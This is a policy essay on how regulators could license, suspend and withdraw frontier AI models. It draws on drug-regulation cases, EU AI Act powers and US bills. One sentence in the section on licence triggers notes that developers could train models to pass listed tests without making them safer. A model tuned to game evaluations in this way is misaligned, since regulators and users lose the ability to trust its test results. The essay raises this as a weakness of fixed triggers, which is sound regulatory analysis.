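If a regulator can remove a product instantly, approval is worthwhile when the product has more than a 44% chance of being safe. This threshold rises to 67% if removal takes three years, and to 80% if the regulator never removes the product. Above 80%, approval is worthwhile however slow removal is, which matches Ottaviani and Wickelgren's result. Between 44% and 80%, the decision depends on the speed of removal. For example, a regulator that can remove products at once should approve one with a 60% chance of being safe, but a regulator that needs three years should not.

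Only the proportions matter here, so the same thresholds apply to products with shorter lives. For an AI model used for two years, taking about seven months to remove it is equivalent to taking three years to remove the ten-year product, provided the danger also comes to light proportionally sooner, after about five months. The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude.

The example also assumes that harm builds up steadily and stops when the product is removed. If an unsafe model did all its damage in one event soon after release, quick removal would be useless. With a single loss of 40, the threshold would be 80% even if the regulator could switch the model off in an hour. Revocation would also fail for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. A strong power to revoke is therefore a poor substitute for testing when the main fear is a sudden catastrophe.

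### When delay at entry is costly

So far the regulator has had only two choices, to approve a product or refuse it for good. In practice it often asks for more tests, which delay the benefits of a safe product. Suppose that a hold of *D* years would reveal for certain whether the product is safe, and that the product will still be obsolete ten years from now. Immediate approval then beats waiting only if

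*D* × *p* > 4(2 + *L*)(1 − *p*)

| Time needed for removal | Chance of safety needed to approve now instead of refusing for good | Instead of a three-year hold | Instead of a one-year hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 73% | 89% |
| Three years | 67% | 87% | 95% |
| Never removed | 80% | 93% | 98% |

A short, informative hold is usually worthwhile, and more so when removal is slow. For a product with an 80% chance of being safe, the regulator should wait up to two years for test results if removal is instant, and up to five if removal takes three years. If the tests would catch only half of unsafe products, those limits fall to one year and two and a half years.

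Delaying a product's release without learning anything deprives people of something that is probably safe. The slow withdrawal of harmful products is therefore a good reason for stricter entry rules only where tests can find the problem before release. Testers can check an AI model for hacking skills in days, so a short delay for that makes sense. A long delay to look for gradual harm to users would achieve much less, because such harm appears mainly in ordinary use.

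Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator either permit full release of an AI model or first require a trial with a limited group of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the AI model can go to everyone or must be withdrawn. In the paper's theoretical model, this policy gives the best outcome for society. A tax on harm does not, because developers may be more optimistic than society about the risks, and the regulator cannot see how optimistic they are.

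Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 is an example of a limited release. Limiting a release makes removal easier, since few people have come to depend on the model. But the early effects may differ from the long-run ones, as Guerreiro and colleagues allow in their model, and a small group of security companies may use a model very differently from the general public.

### What existing laws and proposals say about removal

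American proposals have focused on granting licences. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Under their framework, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules. The framework has no provision for suspending or revoking a licence, or for what happens to a model already in use if its developer stops meeting the conditions.

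The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill the same two U.S. senators introduced that September, is more detailed. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting these duties, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

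But the bill has no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test. If a developer quit the programme, the government could perhaps stop it from providing its model, because the bill defines deployment to include providing access. The government would have no power to make a cooperative developer withdraw a dangerous model. The minimum fine is also small next to the revenue of a successful product such as Vioxx, which brought in almost $7 million a day. The bill would require the department to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements, within 360 days. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to a committee.

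The European Union's AI Act does not make developers wait for approval, but it already lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but a withdrawal request need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make those promises binding and close the matter.

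These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The fines that back them can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026), *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion.

The Commission can request a withdrawal before it opens formal proceedings, according to the implementing rules on EUR-Lex. Before it imposes a fine, it must let the company respond in writing to its preliminary findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page dates these rules to 10 August. An earlier draft gave companies at least 14 days to respond and let the Commission reopen a closed case at any time, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The draft also allowed interim measures in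 urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The technology industry wanted stronger rights of defence, the first request in CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026).

On paper, the Commission can ask for a model's removal much sooner than the FDA can order a drug's withdrawal. But if a company refuses, the Commission's main threat seems to be a fine, and the company could argue its case while the model stays online. Nobody has tested this yet. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in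 extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In late November the Commission was still gathering information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and campaigners were urging it to be ready to remove models from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The office also has few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its model evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The FDA office that approved new drugs had 715 in 2005. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030. Asked about the new powers, the European Commission called informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and said that it might use formal powers where those were not enough. The FDA's private requests to drug companies work in much the same way and have the same weakness,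 which is that a company with a valuable product can keep selling it during the talks.

The United States has a voluntary review system under President Trump's executive order of June 2026. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published the system's framework by 13 October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Without a published framework, a company cannot tell what would make it lose permission to sell, or how it could regain that permission. For now, the government's known way to remove a model is the export control power it used against Fable 5.

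Rasser wants Congress to replace these arrangements with a statutory agency that reviews the security of frontier models. The agency would have its own emergency powers, with remedies in proportion to the problem, and would apply the same process to every developer. Rasser also calls for protection against industry influence, proper funding, and eventual recognition of allied countries' reviews. Unlike the two Senate proposals, Rasser's proposal starts with what to do when someone finds a flaw in a model already on the market.

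### Design options tested on the drug cases

An FDA approval lasts until someone ends it, so delay helps the company, whereas it would hurt the company if the licence expired unless renewed. Under a yearly renewal like the EU's for conditional approvals, Makena's first renewal after its failed trial would have come in February 2020, more than three years before the FDA ordered the drug's withdrawal. Tavneos was also at a disadvantage because its EU authorisation was due to expire.

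An expiry date would probably not have helped with Vioxx. A five-year licence would have run out in May 2004, four months before Merck withdrew the drug, and the FDA saw too little wrong with Vioxx to refuse a renewal. Renewals could also create a backlog like the one in the review of pre-1962 drugs. The agency would then have to let approvals lapse before review, which would deprive patients of effective drugs, or extend them until review, which would make the expiry date pointless. There are far fewer frontier models than drugs, so an AI agency could probably keep up with renewals, perhaps once a year.

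A licence can also set a deadline for the evidence a company has promised, but missing the deadline needs to have a consequence. The sponsors of Makena and Tavneos both fell far behind on required studies. The 2022 reform made missed trial conditions a clearer ground for withdrawal, but the FDA must still go through the whole procedure. An AI licence could instead bar the developer from taking on new customers until the evidence arrives. It would be most useful to demand what outsiders cannot collect themselves, such as usage records and access to a version of the model that stays unchanged long enough to study.

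Withholding evidence should carry a heavier penalty than reporting a problem. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can look for harm before release, which leaves fewer resources for the product, and a regulator that can act only after release. If the regulator has the fines and powers that lead it to the best decisions after release, the company has no reason to look. Finding harm would only bring a fine or, where the danger is great, save the product from a ban but leave no profit. An AI law that revoked licences whenever developers reported flaws could also leave them with no reason to look.

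Regulators and companies can also agree in advance on what results would end a licence. In the Avastin case, the FDA and Genentech had agreed on the confirmatory trials but not on how large a benefit the trials had to show. An AI licence could, for example, end if an outside tester reproduced an attack rated above a stated level on a published scale. Clear published criteria would also make it easier for the regulator to refuse a pointless hearing, as they did for the FDA after 1973.

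But nobody can write a trigger for every danger. Even a trigger for heart attacks might not have applied to Vioxx in 2000, because Merck could attribute the VIGOR result to naproxen. Developers could also train models to pass the listed tests without making them safer in general. Ottaviani and Wickelgren doubt that regulators, who weigh many factors in practice, can usually commit to an exact standard for reversal. So a licence would also need a general safety ground for revocation and a rule for cases where the evidence is inconclusive.

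Figueroa and colleagues offer one such rule. The regulator should be able to ban a product without proof of harm if the expected harm is very large, but not if it is moderate. They are thinking mainly of products that companies cannot easily change, whereas a developer can often repair a hosted model. The rule therefore fits AI best where a repair has failed or nobody knows how to make one.

Suspension followed by a fast hearing would deal with the delay that drug companies exploit most. In the illustrative example, each year that a safe product spends off the market does 1 unit of harm, and each year that an unsafe one stays on does 4. Suspending a product during a hearing therefore does less expected harm than leaving it on the market if the chance that it is unsafe is above 20%. Suspension is easier to justify than refusal at entry, because a hearing should settle whether the product is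 safe, while a permanent refusal would leave that unknown. A longer hearing does not change the 20% threshold, but it increases the harm done by a mistaken suspension.

The cases suggest several conditions for such a power:

- Someone below cabinet rank should hold it. Health secretaries have apparently used their power over drugs only once.
- The agency should publish written reasons within a few days, which the Commerce Department did not do for Fable 5.
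- The suspension should lapse if the agency misses its deadline for a decision. Without such a rule, a case can drift for a decade, like the one over the Concerta generics.
- A court should be able to rule on the order even after it ends. The government lifted the June controls before any judge had considered them.

A suspension can also be partial. Britain, for example, halted Tavneos sales only for new patients. An AI agency could stop new sign-ups, or order a developer to switch off a model's security functions while leaving the rest running. Such an order would have been a reasonable first step with Fable 5, if the developer could carry it out reliably.

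Finally, a regulator could require a company to submit a plan for users who would be dependent on its model before granting a licence. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a company that can influence the cost of reversal will make it higher than is good for society, because a high cost deters the regulator. They give the example of Facebook integrating its platform with WhatsApp's, which makes a break-up more costly. An AI developer has ordinary commercial reasons to build its model into as many products as possible, and this would also make the model more costly to remove later.

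The plan could require the developer to keep an older model ready as a substitute, and hospitals and banks to test a replacement in advance. Most of Fable 5's customers had a substitute the same evening, whereas the Pentagon needed months to replace Claude. A plan would cost money to maintain and would not help if the substitute had the same flaw. But it would shorten removal, and in the example, cutting removal time from three years to zero lowers the entry threshold from 67% to 44%. An agency could offer easier entry to developers who have shown in a drill that they can withdraw a model safely.

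### The dispute over an FDA for AI

Opponents of an FDA for AI object mainly to approval before release, and their most serious argument is that it causes delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of beta blockers, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs. According to the essay, the FDA approved the first one three years after Europe and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The essay cites estimates that delays in approving these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It also describes the AIDS patients and activists who protested outside the FDA in 1988 to demand experimental treatments.

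According to the essay, the delay arises because people blame the FDA when an approved drug kills someone, but hardly anyone notices those who die while waiting for a good drug. Figueroa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that a regulator will be too cautious if it cares about consumers and ignores company profits. When risks are small or moderate, they would limit the regulator's budget for investigations, which is an unusual recommendation for a safety agency.

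These are good reasons to keep entry reviews short. However, the essay compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. Most of a drug's development time is spent on discovery and trials, and the FDA reviewed Vioxx in six months. When an AI model is delayed, people can usually keep using its predecessor, so they lose only the improvement. That loss could still be large if the new model would speed up medical research.

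Concern about slow approval is also a reason to make removal quick. In the example, a regulator that can remove a product at once can safely approve products that a slower one should refuse. Critics often complain that the FDA approves drugs too slowly, and making its approvals easier to undo may be part of the remedy.

Another objection is that licensing would benefit large companies. They can afford lawyers and survive a delayed launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers often cannot. A computing threshold like the one in the 2025 bill would exempt most small developers, but it would not help a new company trying to catch up with the leaders, and competition from such companies may matter most.

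The Cato Institute warns that companies would capture the agency or politicians would use it to punish their enemies. It considers retaliation especially likely in AI because models produce speech and other expressive content. The drug cases give this warning some support. Upjohn lobbied over Panalba, and some of the advisers who voted on Vioxx reportedly had ties to industry. The power to revoke licences could be even more tempting to abuse than the power to refuse them, because a company with millions of customers has more to lose.

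Rasser replies that capture is already a problem without an agency, and points to the influence of Amazon's claims in June. He thinks the task is to build an institution that resists such pressure better than the present arrangements do. His criticism of the June process is fair, but it does not show that a new agency would be independent. Conflict-of-interest rules, published reasons and court review would help, though they would also slow the agency down.

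Out of Control also argues that requiring prior approval for a tool for producing speech looks like an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The drug record doesn't help with this question, because a pill is not a form of expression. An order to remove a model for a demonstrated hacking risk would target a specific danger, so it might be easier to defend in court than a rule that every model needs permission.

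The two sides disagree less about removing models from the market than about licensing them before release. Out of Control accepts a government role in "rapid response to concrete threats". The Cato Institute wants Congress to write a law that covers only significant risks and puts clear limits on the regulators. Rasser also wants a law, but one backed by a permanent agency. Congress could therefore start by creating a power to suspend models, on published grounds and with a fast hearing, and leave general licensing for later. US drug regulation also began with removal. The objection is that a suspension would come too late to prevent harm that happens all at once.
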